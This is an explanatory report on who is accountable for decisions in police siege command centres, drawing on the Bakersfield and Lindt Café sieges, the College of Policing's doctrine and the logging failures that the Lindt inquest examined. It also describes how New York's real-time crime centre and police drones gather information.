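# Computer-assisted decisions in police command centres during a siege, and who is accountable for them

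## What a siege is and how police command one

In policing, a siege is an incident in which an armed or dangerous person holds a building or room, called the stronghold, with or without hostages, while police surround it. Senior officers usually direct the response from a command centre, a room away from the scene. Depending on the city, software there may log events, bring video and emergency calls together, suggest which units to send, or score how dangerous a person seems. When a siege ends badly, someone has to explain the decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. In this field, that duty is called accountability, and working out who owes it takes some knowledge of how police run a siege.

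### The Bakersfield siege

On 2 June 2026 a man took ten school-administration employees hostage on the second floor of an office building in Bakersfield, California. He told police he was wearing explosives and had attached more to some hostages, and officers could see devices that matched his claim, according to KVPR's *Suspect dead after 15-hour hostage situation in downtown Bakersfield* (2026). He tied up five of the ten. Police cleared nearby buildings, including City Hall and their own headquarters a block away, according to the Associated Press report in WHDH's *Suspect who took 10 people hostage in California standoff has been shot*.

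*Inside the hostage negotiations at the Chase Building* (Morley, 2026) reports that the city's negotiators worked only feet from the man. They spoke to him through a door and on a hostage's phone until its battery died. KERO's *Man killed by FBI after 15-hour hostage standoff at Bakersfield Chase building* reports that the authorities sent in food, water and papers from his earlier criminal case, and that two hostages came out. At about 9 p.m. federal authorities took control, and the FBI flew in its Hostage Rescue Team from Virginia. The talks then stalled. At about 4:20 the next morning, FBI agents went in and shot the man dead. The other hostages came out without physical injury, 15 or 16 hours after the siege began (accounts differ).

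Nobody in command knew that night whether the bombs were real, and this mattered more than almost anything else. During the siege, the county sheriff's office helped search the man's home for explosive residue. The searchers found wires but no residue. In KERO's *Kern County sheriff reflects on hostage standoff role, inmate incidents*, Sheriff Donny Youngblood called this encouraging but not "the final say". Sid Patel, who heads the FBI's Sacramento office, said only after the siege that the devices did not appear to be a concern.

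Waiting also put one hostage at risk, because she had diabetes. WHDH reported that she did not have her medicine, while KERO quoted Patel as saying the authorities got medicine to her at one point. On either account, Patel gave the danger to her life as a reason for acting when they did.

The accounts also differ on how much of the operation federal authorities took over. KERO reports that they took over all of it. Hindustan Times' *Bakersfield hostage standoff ends after FBI kills suspect; all hostages rescued safe* quotes a city police spokesperson saying more narrowly that the FBI "assumed SWAT operations", meaning the work of the armed tactical teams. The difference would matter to anyone trying to establish who ordered the entry. The WHDH and KERO accounts of the siege describe phones, bargaining and direct talks with the man, and mention no software that advised anyone.

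### Waiting and going in

For the first half of that night, police followed the standard approach, contain and negotiate, in which officers seal off the stronghold and talk, using force only if that fails. The reasoning is that time usually favours the police. Tempers cool, the person inside gets tired and hungry, and officers learn the layout and prepare an entry in case they need one. *'Time is your biggest tactic'* (Roebuck, 2026) reports on a police podcast that drew much the same lesson from Bakersfield. The approach worked to the end in another California hostage-taking, in which two men seized two US Forest Service biologists. The FBI sent negotiators and a SWAT team and mobilised the Hostage Rescue Team. The men surrendered after nearly ten hours of talks, according to an FBI statement in Life.ru's *В Калифорнии двое мужчин захватили в заложники двух биологов Лесной службы США*.

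Contain and negotiate assumes that delay does not harm the people inside. That assumption fails if a hostage has a medical condition, and it may fail if the captor never meant to bargain. After the 2014 siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney, the coroner found that the approach had failed and that police should have reconsidered it, according to SBS's *Key aspects of Lindt siege police response*.

If police do go in, it matters a great deal whether they chose the moment. Australian police separate a deliberate action, which they plan and time themselves, from an emergency action, which they launch at once when a trigger set in advance is met. The officer who ran the forward command at the Lindt Café for much of the first day gave that trigger as the death or serious injury of hostages, in The New Daily's *Storming Lindt would be ‘brutal’* (2016). (NSW Coroners Court's *Inquest into the deaths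 arising from the Lindt Café siege* also lists an "immediate emergency action" as a category of its own.)

On that definition, an emergency action starts after somebody has come to serious harm, and at a moment the captor has chosen. A deliberate action avoids both problems, and the New South Wales police commissioner told the ABC that it carries the lower risk, according to InDaily (2017). But it exposes everyone inside to gunfire, and perhaps to a bomb, when talking might still have freed them. A suspected bomb makes any entry more frightening for the officers, but Simon Chesterman, a British specialist who led a review of the Sydney siege, thought it made a planned entry more attractive, as SBS reported. Presumably he meant that surprise is most useful against a man who may be able to set off a device.

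The two entries need different authority because they ask different questions of a commander. Before a deliberate action somebody has to judge that going in is now better than going on talking. That is a judgement about the aims of the whole operation, there is usually time to make it, and it belongs with senior officers. An emergency action leaves no time to telephone anyone. Senior officers therefore have to settle the policy beforehand, and the officer close to the stronghold only has to judge whether the trigger has been met. ("Only" is a little unfair: that officer may have to decide from a noise behind a wall.)

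British guidance reaches a similar result by separating approval from authorisation. The guidance is *Command* (2013, last updated August 2025), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. A commander who approves a tactical plan accepts that it is proportionate, workable and able to reduce the risk. A commander gives permission to carry out the plan separately, by authorising it. If the plan changes fundamentally, it needs fresh approval. A real and immediate threat to life may leave no time to ask the appropriate commander. Where that seems likely, the guidance says the limits and command arrangements should be in place from the moment of approval.

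Bakersfield looks closer to a deliberate action. The FBI cited stalled talks, the man's erratic behaviour and a hostage's health as its reasons, and none of the reports describes a sudden attack on a hostage. But this is an inference, because the authorities declined to explain how they ended the siege.

### Who commands

British police divide command into three levels, often called gold, silver and bronze. The College of Policing uses fuller names for armed operations. The strategic firearms commander sets the objectives and any limits on tactics, and keeps overall responsibility. The tactical firearms commander turns those objectives into a plan and runs it. Operational firearms commanders each lead a group of officers carrying out part of the plan. In a siege, a strategic commander might put the hostages' safety ahead of an arrest and rule out certain tactics. The tactical commander would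 then work out how to surround the building and where the entry team should wait.

These are roles, not ranks. The guidance also separates them from the criminal investigation, so the detective leading the inquiry is not allowed to command the armed operation. It allows one possible exception, for kidnaps in which the hostage is still missing and saving life comes first.

Sieges rarely begin with all of this in place. In the first minutes, the police control room supervisor may hold command because they have the radios, the information and an accredited role. A more specialised commander takes over later. Under the guidance, the time of each handover should be recorded, along with confirmation that the incoming commander understands the situation and the decisions already taken. Handovers are likely in long sieges because commanders get tired, and under the same guidance forces should plan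 and record rest periods.

A commander's location affects what they can know. The tactical commander may work near the scene, in a vehicle or in the control room, wherever it is easiest to follow events and give orders. The strategic and tactical commanders can talk more easily if they share a room, but the College warns that this can blur their responsibilities.

In Australia, senior officers direct the operation from a command centre away from the scene, while a forward commander runs the tactics and the negotiation from a forward command post near the stronghold. Authority over entries is split in a similar way. In the Lindt Café siege, senior commanders overruled the head of the tactical unit when he asked for a deliberate action, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette, and the forward commander gave the order for the final entry, according to SBS. The drawback of this structure is that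 the officers with the widest authority depend on the information that reaches them from the forward post.

American police generally put a single incident commander over a tactical team and a negotiation team. The commander has to choose between them when they disagree, since negotiators ask for time and the tactical team may see a chance that will not last. A large siege can also draw in several of the country's many separate police agencies. More than 150 people from the FBI, the city police, Homeland Security Investigations and other bodies went to Bakersfield, so command could change hands partway through.

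### The tactical adviser

Commanders in a British armed operation also have a tactical adviser, who has no command authority. The adviser tells them what the armed officers can and cannot do, which options are workable, what might go wrong with each, and how any limits the strategic commander has set would affect them. The tactical commander must consult an adviser as soon as practicable, and the strategic commander should consider consulting one.

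The College of Policing wants this advice to be independent, so the adviser should be outside the chain of command and take no part in the operation on the ground. The College does not explain why, but an adviser who was about to lead the entry team would have a stake in the plan, and one who answered to the commander might hesitate to criticise the commander's idea. Advisers may advise only on tactics in which they are competent and up to date. They take refresher training every year and must renew their accreditation at least every five years.

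The adviser is accountable for whether the advice was valid and reliable, and must make sure that a record of it exists. The commander is accountable for what he or she did with the advice. If a senior officer from outside the command structure offers a view on the plan, someone must record that view too, and the senior officer is accountable for it.

The adviser's role is the closest match in a British armed operation to a recommendation tool, which is software that proposes a choice, a ranking or a risk level for a person to accept or reject. The match is only partial, because a commander can ask a human adviser why one option looks better than another and whether the adviser has ever seen the tactic used. If a program gives the advice, the commander can remain responsible for the decision, but someone must also be responsible for the advice, because a program cannot be held accountable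 for being wrong.

### The National Decision Model

British police teach everyone in the service, including commanders, to reason through the same sequence of six elements, set out in the College of Policing's *National decision model*. Bakersfield can illustrate them, although the commanders there were not using a British model.

The first element of the national decision model is the Code of Ethics, which applies to all the others. Avon and Somerset Police's *National decision model* turns the code into questions that officers can ask, including whether they could explain the decision in public. Their duty to account for a decision therefore begins before they make it.

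Next the commander gathers information and intelligence, asking what is happening, what they know, what they do not know, and what more they need at that moment. In Bakersfield, the obvious unknown was whether the devices would explode, and the search of the man's home was an attempt to find out.

The third element is to assess the threat and risk and develop a working strategy. A commander would have had to weigh the danger of an explosion during an entry against the danger to a sick hostage during a long wait, without a firm probability for either. The College of Policing asks that a working strategy rank threats by priority, be achievable, and change as the facts change. It also asks for a record of the strategy and the reasons for it.

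Commanders then consider powers and policy, which are what the law and the police force's own rules allow. In Britain, commanders of an armed operation must keep the use of lethal force and the risk to the public as low as they can.

Fifth, the commander identifies options and contingencies. The tactical adviser is most useful at this step. The options in Bakersfield would have included more talking, another exchange of supplies for hostages, and a planned entry. The obvious contingency was an emergency entry if the man began to hurt people.

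Last, the commander acts, reviews what happened, and works through the model again with any new information from the review. The College of Policing's *Decision models* (2026) tells all commanders to repeat the stages as information arrives. It reserves the national model for incidents that police handle alone. When other agencies share the response, as ambulance and fire crews might at a siege, commanders use a joint decision model instead, whose five stages closely follow the last five of the police model.

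The national model allows for fast-moving incidents, in which officers may be unable to keep the stages separate or follow them in order, but they are still expected to keep to the basic duty to protect and serve the public. Officers can also use the same elements to review a decision afterwards, so a commander may have to justify a choice under headings there was no time to work through when making it. The model sets out how police want commanders to think, but it is not evidence that they think this way in practice.

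### What software can do

Software can be used at nearly every stage of this reasoning. The College of Policing's *Command support* (2013) says that technology can help commanders decide well, but warns that too much information can leave them barely able to decide. It also warns that a commander in a control room who relies on images on a screen may "command through a keyhole", overlooking whatever the camera does not show.

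How much a program contributes to a decision depends on whether it records, informs, recommends or acts. It records when it keeps a timed account of events, such as a decision log of what a commander knew, what advice they received, what they decided and why. It informs when it shows something without proposing a choice, such as a live camera feed or a transcript of an emergency call. It recommends when it suggests a unit to send or a level of risk for a person to accept or reject. It acts when its output takes effect without anyone approving it at the time.

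One product can do several of these things. Computer-aided dispatch, the software that records and ranks emergency calls, may propose a patrol car for an officer to confirm or assign the car itself, depending on how the police have set it up. The assignment is automatic if the car is sent even when the officer at the screen does nothing.

Informing is harder to distinguish from recommending. A map that colours one address red is not strictly a recommendation, but most officers would take it as advice to be careful there.

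## How a siege command centre records and shares information: the Lindt Café siege

Software that only records and shares information can still affect what police do in a siege, because commanders can act only on the information they receive. The siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney, on 15 and 16 December 2014, is probably the best-documented example. New South Wales police kept their records in four computer systems, all of them logs or databases. After a 23-week inquest, the coroner, Michael Barnes, published his findings in May 2017. In them he traced individual messages through the police operation, often to the minute. The findings run to 472 pages, according to The Strategist's *The Lindt Café siege* (2017).

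### What happened

At 9.41 a.m. the café's manager, Tori Johnson, rang 000, the Australian emergency number, and read out a message at gunpoint. He said there were 20 hostages, though police later identified 18. The gunman, Man Haron Monis, tried to keep his name from the police. He was facing charges over the murder of his former wife and over numerous sexual assaults. He had a sawn-off shotgun and claimed to have a bomb. He demanded a live debate on national radio with the prime minister, Tony Abbott, and later demanded an Islamic State flag.

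Officers reached the café within minutes and adopted a contain-and-negotiate strategy, which the coroner considered right at that stage. At about noon, officers trained for terrorist incidents took over. An assistant commissioner acted as strategic commander in the Police Operations Centre, the force's command centre, and decided whether to approve a deliberate action. Mark Murdoch held that post until about 10.15 p.m., followed by Mark Jenkins. The forward commander worked from a club, several kilometres from the command centre and out of sight of the café.

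The negotiators never managed to speak to Monis, who made his hostages talk for him. Five hostages escaped during the afternoon. At 2.03 the next morning several more ran out, and Monis fired his gun for the first time. About ten minutes later he shot Johnson dead and tactical officers went in. Fragments of police bullets killed another hostage, Katrina Dawson. The coroner called her death "a terrible accident" (The New Daily, 2017). Monis also died.

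### Four systems and the people they shut out

The findings from NSW Coroners Court describe four systems that different groups of officers used side by side.

| System | Contents | Main users | Use during the siege |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSurv | Running log of observations, intelligence and some decisions | Tactical officers, negotiators and the intelligence officers who supported them | The busiest and most up-to-date log |
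| Indigo | General log for major operations | Investigators at the command centre | Few entries, many of them typed in hours late |
| Eagle-i | Documents for criminal investigations | Investigators | Meant mainly for the period after the siege |
| Noggin | Intelligence database | A joint group from the state police, the federal police and the domestic security service | Apparently not open to anyone outside the group |

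An intelligence officer opened the iSurv log at 10.27 a.m. Officers with access could read it and add to it on a phone or tablet, so a new observation could reach all of them almost at once. But all the entries appeared together, and readers could not filter them or easily tell a commander's decision from a raw observation. The larger problem was that the investigators and the joint intelligence group could not open iSurv, and both commanders could see it only through the tactical officers and negotiators who happened to be near them.

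The forward commander could not use iSurv, the main log, apparently because access was tied to the State Protection Group, the specialist branch to which the tactical officers and negotiators belonged. The forward commander could never come from that branch, because the force wanted somebody neutral to choose between more talking and an armed entry. The coroner agreed with that aim. The night forward commander had a laptop, but it did not work and would not have given him access to iSurv if it had.

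Other people at the forward post had similar trouble. The joint intelligence group's liaison officer there had no access to iSurv, and until about 6 p.m. he had no computer, printer or email either. By the time the group's summaries reached him, other officers had already circulated them through iSurv.

Much of the record was on paper. Each commander had a scribe, who could usually hear only one side of a telephone call, and commanders later said this made their logs inaccurate or incomplete. The negotiators kept the hostages' names on a whiteboard. At 6 p.m. the joint intelligence group issued a summary that left out seven names that had been on the whiteboard since at least 3.30 p.m. The group corrected the summary two hours later.

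### The gunman's name

According to the coroner, at 11.30 a.m. detectives who had investigated the murder of Monis's former wife strongly suspected that he was the man in the live television coverage. They reported this up the chain of command and to certain intelligence officers, but the information took about three hours to reach either commander.

The joint intelligence group issued its first summary at 2 p.m. without mentioning Monis. He was already on its list of possible gunmen with six or seven others, but the group considered none of them more likely than the rest. At 2.15 a barrister who had once represented Monis, and had seen him in the café that morning, rang the National Security Hotline to say he suspected Monis was the gunman. Just before 2.30 both commanders heard that several reliable sources had named Monis. The negotiators, who perhaps had the most use for the name, learned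 it only because one of them overheard someone telling the forward commander.

Police told the inquest that they needed independent confirmation, and that speculation by officers in either command post would have been dangerous. The coroner accepted that they could not have confirmed the name before 2.30, but not that commanders had to wait for confirmation before hearing it. The suspicion came from detectives who knew Monis well, and from about noon they could have passed it on as a suspicion. Commanders could then have used it to judge the risk, and negotiators to decide how to approach him.

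Wider access to iSurv would have solved only part of this problem. Detectives gathered documents on Monis for the log from midday, so commanders with access might have seen his name sooner. But somebody still had to be willing to enter an unconfirmed name, and the log had no good way of marking it as unconfirmed. If the name had appeared unmarked among established facts, the police's worry about speculation would have been reasonable.

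Once police had Monis's name, they could look for evidence of a bomb at his home. They had legal authority for the search by 3 p.m. but did not begin it until after 11 p.m. The officer in charge of the investigation gave several reasons for waiting, including that Monis might hear of the search and retaliate, and that his partner, who was in the home, might start a second siege. The coroner thought the case for searching outweighed these reasons. The command centre heard at 11.30 p.m. that the searchers had found nothing of interest, but the forward post apparently did not hear until 2 a.m. The coroner did not criticise this delay, because finding nothing at the home could neither confirm nor rule out a bomb in the café.

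In the week before the siege, people made 18 complaints to the hotline about Monis's Facebook page, and seven of them went to the state police. Nobody reviewed the complaints during the siege. The coroner called this inexplicable, though he doubted it made any difference, since police had much the same material from Monis's website.

### The lights in Martin Place

At 8.38 p.m. a hostage rang the negotiators to say that Monis wanted the lights in Martin Place, outside the café, switched off. National policy forbade police to give in to terrorist demands, but this demand had nothing to do with his politics. The tactical officers also wanted less light outside. The negotiators had spent the whole day trying to get Monis to the phone, and this was a nearly ideal opportunity.

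The negotiation coordinator at the forward post passed the demand to switch off the lights to the negotiation commander in the command centre and waited for an answer. The coordinator thought the command centre made such decisions, so he did not tell the forward commander. The negotiation commander thought the coordinator had rung only to discuss the demand, though he did raise it with others in the command centre. Murdoch discussed it, heard that darkness would help the tactical officers, and went off duty without deciding. Police had also asked the electricity company how to switch the lights off, and the company had explained two ways.

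Jenkins took over as strategic commander knowing none of this. The command centre had no set agenda for handovers, and nobody mentioned the lights. The negotiators changed shift around midnight, and the new team did not know about the demand either. When a hostage repeated it at 12.53 a.m., they had to find out again how to turn the lights off. At 1.12 a.m. the same hostage said she would be shot in 15 minutes if the lights stayed on. At 1.59 a.m. Jenkins authorised an offer to switch them off in return for the release of all the women, and four minutes later the hostages ran.

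A listening device picked up Monis at 9.24 and 9.31 p.m. telling the hostages that another call would be pointless because the police were not taking him seriously. The force nevertheless argued that he could not have cared much about the lights, because he let the demand drop for hours.

This is the failure a better log would most clearly have prevented. Police could have kept a list of open demands, with an officer responsible for each, where both commanders and the next shift could see it. The demand about the lights would then have been on the list at 10.15 p.m. and again at midnight. This needed no sophisticated software, and the coroner thought even some extra whiteboards for demands would have helped. The negotiators had one whiteboard, which they had used for the hostages' names.

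### Hostages' calls to the emergency number

Hostages rang 000 at least five times during the siege. Operators are trained to find out where an emergency is and send help, which suited Johnson's first call but was little use at 12.28 p.m., when a hostage rang to say that Monis would shoot someone unless police moved back within two minutes. The hostage rang again at 12.56 to ask for vehicles near the café to be moved. The operator did not know what the negotiators knew, or what they needed to find out. At one point she spoke to him about the stress she was under.

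Police sent negotiators to the call centre at Tuggerah, north of Sydney, but none were there for those two calls. The force told the inquest that it already had a system for transferring 000 calls. The coroner could find no sign that anyone had transferred a call from the café to the negotiators, so he took the force to mean only that its equipment could transfer calls.

The calls after midnight had a different cause. Hostages rang the negotiators' number at 12.30, 12.31, 12.32 and 12.47 a.m. and got no answer, so one of them rang 000 about the lights at 12.35 and 12.48. The outgoing and incoming negotiators were then holding their handover in the next office. The force suggested that the phone system had diverted the calls elsewhere in the building, but the coroner thought it more likely that the phone had rung and nobody had picked it up. Four other calls had gone unanswered at around 8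 p.m. The coroner recommended that negotiators hand over one at a time, so that somebody who knows the situation is always free to answer.

### What commanders heard from inside

Police had no camera inside the café. From 7.14 p.m. they had a listening device, borrowed from the federal police, but neither command post could listen to it directly. An officer at a separate listening post took notes and sent the negotiators text messages. He could not replay anything, and he was also answering unrelated phone calls.

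Between 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. one officer sent 22 of these messages, which together described a fairly calm café. They reported that Monis had asked after the hostages' welfare and hoped everyone would be home by morning. They left out his threat that something terrible would happen if the police made plans, and his regret at not having shot one of the men who escaped. The coroner did not blame the officer, given the poor sound and everything else he had to do. But the negotiators and the commanders they briefed were relying on what one person had chosen to report after hearing the audio once, and they had no practical way to check it against the recording.

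At 1.43 a.m. Johnson texted his partner that Monis was "increasingly agitated". A second text read "tell police", and his partner did so immediately. The message reached the negotiators' liaison officer, and another negotiator wrote it in their log at 1.58, but neither commander saw it, nor did the psychiatrist advising the police. At about 1.50 the psychiatrist had told the forward commander that the café was calm and seemed to be settling down for the night.

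The coroner thought the failure to pass on the text was a significant omission, but he could not conclude that the siege would have gone differently if it had reached the commanders. Somebody recorded the message within about 15 minutes, but in a log that neither commander was reading, so entering information in a log does not ensure that commanders see it.

Police technicians set up ten video feeds from cameras outside the café, and some of these appeared on screens in the two command posts. Nobody in either post had the job of watching them, so staff noticed a change only if they happened to be looking.

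### The planned entry

The tactical unit prepared a plan for a deliberate action, but the strategic commanders declined to approve it. Murdoch told the inquest that he was still confident of a negotiated outcome and did not think Monis "had it in him" to harm the hostages. Jenkins also expected the talks to succeed, and said he was most optimistic at 1.58 a.m., five minutes before the shot.

A panel of British police experts told the inquest that the police should have planned to order a deliberate action once negotiation looked unlikely to work. The coroner judged that this point came in the late afternoon or early evening at the latest. Monis had refused throughout to speak to the police, had released nobody, and had got almost nothing he asked for. The force replied that negotiation can take days and that progress cannot be plotted on a graph. The negotiation commander regarded buying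 time as an achievement in itself.

Dr Brown, a British specialist in negotiation, suggested things police could count, including emotional outbursts, the length of conversations, hostages released, weapons given up and injuries. None of the police negotiators knew of these measures or of position papers, the short reports in which British negotiators tell commanders every few hours what the captor has demanded and whether the talks are making progress. The coroner accepted that no checklist fits every siege, but he criticised the police for having no method of telling whether waiting was working, even though they had refused the planned entry on the grounds that it was working.

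The psychiatrist's advice also had a strong influence. In a teleconference at about 3.35 p.m. he said that Monis was "grandstanding". Murdoch took this to mean that Monis was bluffing. The head of the State Protection Group took it to mean that Monis wanted attention as the first Islamic State operative in Australia, which was closer to what the psychiatrist said he had meant. Two hours later the psychiatrist warned the negotiators that Monis's narcissism could make him dangerous if he was frustrated for long enough, but the warning did not reach either commander.

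The force had no written policy on the psychiatrist's role. He had worked on domestic sieges, but he also advised on Islamic State's methods, in which the coroner found he had no expertise. The British rules for tactical advisers guard against advice outside an adviser's expertise. A written note of the advice and how Murdoch understood it would at least have given someone a chance to notice that Murdoch had misunderstood.

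The coroner attributed the failure to approve the plan mainly to the strategic commanders, who were reluctant to accept its risks. The plan was risky because Monis might have had a bomb. The coroner did not accept that the forward commanders' lack of tactical experience had caused the failure. The logs contained hardly any reasons for the commanders' decisions, so the inquest had to reconstruct their thinking largely from what they said afterwards.

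### The ten minutes after the first shot

According to the daytime forward commander, the death or serious injury of a hostage would trigger an emergency action. At 2.03 a.m. Monis fired as hostages were escaping, but the shot alone did not show whether he had killed or seriously injured a hostage. The night forward commander spent the next ten minutes trying to find out what was going on. The coroner thought it reasonable to infer that the psychiatrist's reassurance, given a quarter of an hour earlier, had played some part in this response.

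Information arrived late or in fragments. The main listening device sent its recordings in blocks. At about 2.05 it picked up Monis telling Johnson where to stand and loading a shell into the gun, but the officer at the listening post could not hear this until 2.09. At about 2.06 Monis ordered Johnson to put his hands on his head, which the officer could not hear until 2.11.

At or just before 2.10, an officer interviewing the escaped hostages passed on an account of the first shot, which reached both command posts. Nobody on the forward commander's staff had been assigned to ask those hostages urgently whether Monis had aimed at anyone, and the coroner said somebody should have been. Also at 2.10, Jenkins rang an acting deputy commissioner to tell him about the shot. The coroner considered the call part of Jenkins's job, though he noted that the two men apparently did not discuss entering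 the café.

A police sniper saw a hostage on his knees, flinching when Monis fired a second time, but the sniper's observations did not reach commanders effectively. At 2.13 Monis killed Johnson. Counsel assisting the coroner (the lawyers who present the evidence at an inquest) said Jenkins telephoned an order for an emergency action at 2.14. They thought he had the power to give this order but could not know enough from the command centre for it to be useful.

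Johnson's family argued that the recordings alone gave police enough warning to save him. Counsel pointed out that this left officers two minutes to understand what they were hearing and get inside, and that the sounds made full sense only alongside what the sniper had seen. The coroner agreed with the family that police had monitored the device inadequately. He also said that the ten minutes without decisive action were "too long", according to RNZ.

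A shared log might have brought the sniper's report and the hostages' account of the shot together sooner, but it could not have removed the delay in the recordings. Someone would still have had to decide whether a shot with no known victim justified entering the café.

### The commissioner's email

At 11.59 p.m. the police commissioner, Andrew Scipione, emailed Jenkins and two others about a video that Monis had made his hostages record and post on YouTube. "Let's move to have it pulled down from youtube asap," he wrote, and added that he would leave it with them. Seven minutes later Jenkins answered "on to it".

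Under the force's protocols, executive officers such as the commissioner were to stay out of operational decisions except in exceptional circumstances. Catherine Burn, one of Scipione's deputies, explained this rule to the inquest by saying that a senior officer's great idea might be irrelevant or out of date, because the commander knew things the senior officer did not. Scipione said he had meant the email as a suggestion for operational officers to consider. He had not asked the negotiators how removing the video might affect their work.

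The coroner accepted this account of his intentions. But the email was worded as an order, and its recipients seem to have treated it as one. The email did no harm, because operational officers had already decided to have the video taken down. But if the removal had enraged Monis, it would have been hard to say who had decided on it.

A note by Jenkins's scribe raised a similar question. At 10.57 p.m. the scribe wrote that the deliberate action plan was to be used as a last resort, followed by the letters "COP", presumably for Commissioner of Police. The note could mean that the commissioner had decided when police could enter the café. The coroner concluded that Commissioner Scipione had not intervened improperly, but he needed evidence from outside the log to do so. The scribe might have settled the matter by recording who had spoken and whether it was an order.

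### Whom the coroner blamed

The coroner held Monis alone responsible for the deaths. SBS's *Lindt siege* reported that he was especially critical of those who had advised the police commanders and of the ten-minute delay, among other things. He thought the commanders had underestimated Monis, partly because they received incomplete information and partly because they did not challenge the advice they were given. He also thought the negotiators and their superiors had mismanaged the demand about the lights.

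The coroner was more forgiving of officers he thought had been working within a poor system. He did not fault the emergency operators or the officers at the listening post. The psychiatrist had made serious errors, but the coroner attributed them mostly to the lack of guidelines and refused the families' request to bar him from future sieges. Burn had deleted text messages she sent and received during the siege. The coroner accepted that this was routine tidying and that nothing important was lost, but said it would have been better to keep them.

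Much of the argument at the inquest was about hindsight. The Conversation described the coroner's approach as practical, because he thought hindsight could benefit both the police and the public. He also tried to separate hindsight from blame. But in assessing the commanders' view of Monis, he found that more rigorous analysis could have revealed the danger at the time.

The force described the pieces of information that went missing as few and minor "exceptions", and it defended its handling of the lights. But it accepted that it should have had officers dedicated to watching the video screens, that iSurv might be better than text messages for reporting what a listening device picks up, and that its log-keeping could improve.

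### What a decision log should contain

Katrina Dawson's family proposed that someone record every strategic or operational decision a commander makes, along with the advice the commander received and the reasons for the decision. British police already keep a similar log in armed operations. The coroner commended the proposal but left the exact design to the police.

Each part has a practical use during the siege. A new commander who reads only "planned entry refused" doesn't learn why. If the log adds that the refusal rested on confidence in the negotiations, the new commander can consider whether that confidence is still justified six hours later. Recording the advice matters because advisers and commanders can misunderstand each other, as Murdoch and the psychiatrist did. If advice came from software, the same rule would mean keeping what the program displayed at the time, because its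 output might have changed by the time anyone investigated.

Information other than decisions also went missing at the Lindt Café. The coroner wanted police to have a way to record outstanding tasks, mark them as done and show them to everyone who needed to know. British experts said that negotiators should record every demand, the response to it and the strategies they had considered, including the use of outside intermediaries. The coroner also suggested categories for iSurv that would separate observations from analysis and decisions.

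All this takes effort from people who are already busy, and the siege gives some reason to doubt that adding a field to a screen would be enough. Tactical and negotiation commanders could already use iSurv to record and share their decisions, but they seldom did.

### The recommendations and what followed

Three of the coroner's 45 recommendations deal most directly with information systems. In Recommendation 10, the coroner asked the force to investigate developing an integrated intelligence system that would give selected officers secure access to all the information platforms and let them record and share operational decisions. Recommendation 6 was that this system should record every command decision with its reasons and pass those decisions on. Recommendation 9 was for procedures and equipment to transfer hostages' calls quickly from 000 to the officers handling the siege.

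Recommendation 10 is fairly weakly worded, since a force can investigate a system without ever building one. Police had told the inquest that they were already reviewing their logging systems against international best practice, but gave no concrete details. They were more specific about staff and procedures, saying they had appointed a second full-time negotiation coordinator, set up a new system for managing intelligence liaison officers, and tightened their checks on hotline reports.

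Information-sharing between emergency services became an issue again after a different kind of attack, the killings at the Westfield shopping centre in Bondi Junction in April 2024. The state coroner's report, *Inquest into the deaths at Westfield Bondi Junction on 13 April 2024* (O'Sullivan, 2026), made 23 recommendations. Some concern how well the emergency services can work together, according to APO's *State Coroner of New South Wales*.

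## What today's command centres collect and summarise automatically

Commanders at the Lindt Café siege could not open logs that held important information. In Manchester, too much information had to pass through Inspector Dale Sexton, the force duty officer, who took initial command after a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. The attack was not a siege, but after false reports of gunshots the police also prepared for a gunman.

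Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry, found that Sexton quickly had more tasks than he could manage. This affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided, according to PA Media's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). Sexton correctly declared Operation Plato, the national plan for a marauding armed terrorist, but did not tell the other emergency services. The plan allowed police to mark out a zone that only trained firearms officers may enter, so ambulance and fire crews needed to know about it. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* also reports that the control rooms had no shared radio channel and that Sexton did not keep his declaration under review.

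The police had reason to expect the overload. Inspectors had found that the force's plan relied too much on the duty officer and warned of shortcomings six months before the bombing, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*. The inquiry found that by 2017 the force knew the problem well and had done too little about it.

Software could do some of this work for a duty officer, for instance by sending a declaration to every control room at once. Many American police departments have adopted real-time crime centres, where analysts in one room search cameras, calls and records for the commander.

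### New York's centre

More than 300 American police departments have a real-time crime centre, according to the centres' national association. New York opened the first in 2005, with an $11 million grant and a search engine connected to 35 data sources. Police1's *At NYPD’s real time crime center, the future of policing has arrived* reports that the centre now has several thousand public and private cameras and supports 36,000 officers in 77 precincts. Investigators, all of them sworn police officers, staff it round the clock.

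Suppose a woman in a New York flat rings 911, whispers that her partner has a gun, and hangs up. The Domain Awareness System, which the city's police use to see most of their data, can show officers information from the call in real time. They can use the address to find earlier calls, and can search crime and domestic violence reports. If they have the man's name, they can look for arrests, warrants, firearm licences, phone numbers, vehicles and people connected with him. Number-plate readers may have photographed his car that morning. Detectives, sergeants and more senior officers can view live footage from nearby street cameras.

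All this comes from the NYPD's policy on the system, *Domain Awareness System* (2026), which describes what the software can do but does not report on any particular siege. According to the policy, the system mostly provides information, though its alerts about possible threats at an address come closer to advice.

Descriptions of the system differ on how much it analyses. AVNetwork's *A Centralized Approach*, a trade press article, credits it with artificial intelligence for face recognition and prediction. The police policy rules out face recognition, biometric measurement and video analytics within the system. The difference may partly depend on what counts as part of the system, because officers can take an arrest photograph from it and run face recognition elsewhere. The department removed from its draft policy a sentence that denied any use of artificial intelligence or machine learning.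 It said members of the public had pointed out that these terms have no standard definition.

Someone investigating a siege afterwards would have records of some things but not others. Whenever anyone searches for or opens information, the system makes a log entry that nobody can alter, so an investigator could establish what an officer looked up. But the system cannot store video from street cameras, and somebody has to ask a specialist unit to keep it. The police also have small cameras that they can lower into position or hold round a corner on a pole. According to NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026), the department keeps no video or sound from these. In a siege, such a camera might give the only view of the stronghold before officers enter, and an inquest would then have to rely on what officers remembered seeing.

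### Drones

Rose (2026) reported in *Two hostages are released, but standoff with man after bomb threat* that a police drone flew overhead during the Bakersfield siege, and quoted a police sergeant who listed a drone team among the units there. The report does not say what information the drone collected or whether it affected a decision.

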